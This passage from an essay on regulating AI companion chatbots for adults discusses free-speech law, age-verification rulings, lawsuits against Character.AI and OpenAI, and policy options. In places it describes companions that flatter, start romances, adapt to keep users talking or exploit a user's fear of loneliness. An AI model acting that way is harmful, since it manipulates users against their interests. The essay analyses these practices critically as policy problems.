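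Regulators know roughly what a given amount of alcohol does to the body, and they can point to the harm drinkers do to others, through drunk driving and violence, to justify limits that Mill would have accepted. With AI companions, nobody knows how much conversation is harmful, and there is no equivalent of the drunk driver. But unlike alcohol, a companion can adapt to what keeps a particular user talking.

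FIRE compares chatbots with earlier media that caused alarm, such as the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Hundreds of people complained to the government about the broadcast, but no punishment followed. Novels are comparable too, since they stir strong feelings in readers who know the characters don't exist, and a free society doesn't limit how much fiction people read. The comparison fits a user who directs a romance as fiction, but not a character that acts on its own initiative, because a novel is the same for every reader and can't detect when someone is about to stop reading.

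De Freitas lists seven features that can strengthen attachment and finds that pets share five of them with AI companions, at least in part: they respond, are available, seem to have an inner life, don't judge, and arouse the urge to give care. In one study De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Few people would want the state to stop adults from loving a dog, but a dog differs from an AI companion in that it really needs its owner, often gets them out of the house, and doesn't belong to a company that can change its character overnight.

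### Whether a companion's words are protected speech

In the United States, laws that restrict what companions say to adults must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the two main tests. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts usually apply this test to laws that depend on what the speech is about. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law only has to serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary.

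In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, Judge Anne Conway considered in May 2025 whether any of this applies to an AI companion. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, citing a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who weren't allowed to buy beer.

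But Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway replied that the company had to show how the two were alike, for example that both communicate ideas, and that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The judge also let claims against Google proceed, counting the model's human-like nature among the alleged defects.

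The ruling left the question open, and other judges don't have to follow it. No appeals court reviewed it because the parties later settled. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives both sides' views. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that without protection for chatbot output, the government could restrict the viewpoints people can get from chatbots. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents families, answers that a chatbot isn't communicating any person's thoughts.

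In a student law journal article, *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) argues that judges should consider the audience's rights instead of the machine's. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request delivery of foreign communist propaganda. The people who wanted to read it had rights under the Constitution, even though the foreign governments that sent it may not have. A later court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, but it didn't decide whether people had a right to listen to him.

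This is the better approach, because Lena's interest in what she reads doesn't depend on what Adam is. But a company could use its customers' right to listen against every rule on chatbots. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas a system communicates but not the way a company built it. That line is hard to draw for a companion. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, while a companion's alleged defect may consist of what it says.

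### Flattery, opinions and training

New York's rules for minors include a ban on personal opinions. If a legislature extended that ban to adults, Adam couldn't tell Lena, "Personally, I'd leave him," but could presumably still say, "Many people would leave him." The state could argue that both sentences contain the same advice, so the law regulates only the pretence that a person is giving it. A company would answer that an inspector has to read the sentence to find the violation, as is typical of laws about content. The company's argument seems stronger, especially where an adult has chosen the pretence.

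A ban on flattery would be even harder to defend, because a court would have to decide whether Lena's essay deserved the praise. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the same reasoning to the Garcia case. It argues that the case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, whatever the lawyers call the defect. But the America First Policy Institute argues that states can regulate chatbots much as they regulate comparable products offline.

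Rules about training are easier to defend legally. A law could forbid a company to reward its model for keeping people online, and an inspector could check this in the company's records without reading any conversations. The company might argue that choosing what to reward is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of articles. But in a 2024 case on social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether an algorithm expresses anything if it just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. A company that trains Adam only to hold attention would likewise have trouble showing that its choice of reward expresses a message.

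Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports a ruling that supports the same conclusion. A federal appeals court held that the trade association NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are protected expression. The ruling may not apply to companions, because they produce the words themselves, while feeds arrange other people's posts.

### The Supreme Court on age checks

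On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes commercial websites check ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the majority applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, so the burden on adults who have to prove their age is only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, said that the law directly regulated speech, and that having to give personal information to a site that might sell or lose it would deter adults.

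The decision helps states that want age checks for sexually explicit companions, but its relevance to affection or flattery is doubtful. According to the Congressional Research Service, obscenity is so far the only category in which the Supreme Court has let legislatures set different limits on content for adults and minors. In 2011, the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and noted that the country had no long tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children. The country has no long tradition of keeping compliments from children either, so the same objection could apply to limits on flattery by companions.

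The decision gives even less support to limits on what adults may hear after proving their age. The majority accepted that adults have a right to the material and allowed Texas only to make access less convenient.

### Lawsuits that may settle the question

No suit against a companion chatbot law appears to be pending as of early December 2026, and the closest parallels concern social media. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) describes a November case in which the companies argue that the state is overriding their editorial discretion and parents' choices. If the courts treat autoplay as design rather than speech, a rule against notifications in which a chatbot says it is lonely would probably survive too, but a rule against a chatbot saying "I love you" would still be open to challenge.

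Other cases test whether a state can make a company deliver a message. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes a suit that NetChoice filed on 13 November over warnings that social media sites will have to show. In a similar suit against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) notes that a federal judge has blocked Colorado's warnings for minors, a decision now on appeal. A notice that a companion is an AI system is easier to defend than these warnings because it states a plain fact. On the current evidence, it would be harder to defend a notice that companions cause dependence.

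The timing of a legal challenge may also matter. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* covers xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that creates fake nude images. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and sued only days before it took effect. xAI has appealed. Anyone who wants to stop New York's second companion law before 1 January 2027 could soon face the same objection.

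The federal government might also sue. ABA Journal reports that a December 2025 executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considers too burdensome to innovation.

### Options between a ban and no rule

A state that accepts part of each argument can choose among several milder measures for adults.

| Option | What adults keep | Main cost |
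|---|---|---|
| Neutral default, warmth on request | Every feature, after one deliberate choice | An extra step that keen users will click through |
| Limits users set for themselves | Every feature, within hours they choose | No help for people who never set a limit |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Every feature that serves them | Uncertainty about what serves them |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Whatever companies still dare to offer | Excessive caution towards users who were never at risk |
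| Audits of dependence | Every feature, with better information about its effects | Expense, and the collection of intimate data |
| Ban on optimising for time spent | Every feature, including affection | Difficult inspections, and substitutes for the banned target |

New York has something close to a neutral default, since adults get the restricted version until they pass an age check. A better approach for adults would be to unlock the full version only if they say they want a character that expresses feelings. The company would ask them this in plain words, not through the character. This would change little on Replika, whose customers came for such a character. It would do more on general-purpose assistants, where some people gradually enter a romance that the chatbot started.

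Limits that users set for themselves are the easiest to reconcile with Mill. Gambling law provides a model, and the CHATBOT Act in Congress would give parents a similar tool for their children. Ambrose advises governments not to regulate time limits for children but supports controls that parents choose, and the same distinction applies equally well to adults who choose their own. Limits imposed by the state are much harder to justify. FIRE objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would shut down certain companions for 24 hours whenever a user expresses possible thoughts of self-harm. The objection is also persuasive on practical grounds, because the shutdown would come when the user most needs an answer.

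Legal scholars developed the duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data. Jack Balkin compares such companies with doctors and lawyers, who may not use their clients' secrets against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a broader duty, under which companies may not design products that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. Under such a duty, Adam's maker couldn't use what Lena had told him about her fear of being alone to sell her a renewal.

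Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that the comparison with doctors works, because company directors also owe duties to shareholders who profit from the conflict. A second difficulty is deciding what Lena's interests are. If a regulator decides, the duty becomes a form of hard paternalism. The duty would respect her more if it were tied to goals she has stated, such as sleeping by midnight.

Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes California's SB 243 as the first AI chatbot law that lets individuals sue. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability, the law on defective goods, to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government. Plaintiffs are also suing under older laws. MLex's *Companion chatbots face growing legal risk after adult users sue OpenAI* covers a group of suits in California. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida sued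 OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion".

Liability leaves companies free to decide how to prevent harm, and they know their products better than a legislature does. FIRE replies that courts have long refused to hold rappers or broadcasters liable for the psychological effect of their words. That reply is less convincing if a company had records of a user staying up with its character until 4 a.m. for weeks, because a rapper has no such information about listeners. But courts would still struggle with slow harms, such as a friendship that lapses over two years.

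Audits could supply the missing evidence. De Freitas wants researchers to measure comfort and a feeling of responsibility for the companion as separate motives for using it, and auditors to ask which of these motives a feature appeals to. California will require audits of risks to children, while China's safety assessments apply to services for adults but don't directly measure dependence. A useful audit would randomly give some consenting users a less affectionate version and compare their sleep, contact with friends and wish to cut down with those of users who kept the usual version. Without such a comparison, an auditor would only learn that heavy users differ from light ones. The cost could be hard on small developers, so it would make sense to require audits only of services above a certain number of users.

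A ban on optimising for time spent addresses the worry about profit most directly and leaves adults every feature they enjoy. China comes closest, since it forbids companies to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal. New York restricts engagement-driven design only for minors and only where it overrides a safety rule. A full ban would outlaw Chai's reward model that predicted whether the user would keep writing. It would probably still allow the one that predicted whether users would accept a reply without asking for another, even though that model was better at bringing users back. The ban also wouldn't stop a company from training on ratings, which can make a chatbot warmer and more flattering even if the company doesn't measure time spent.
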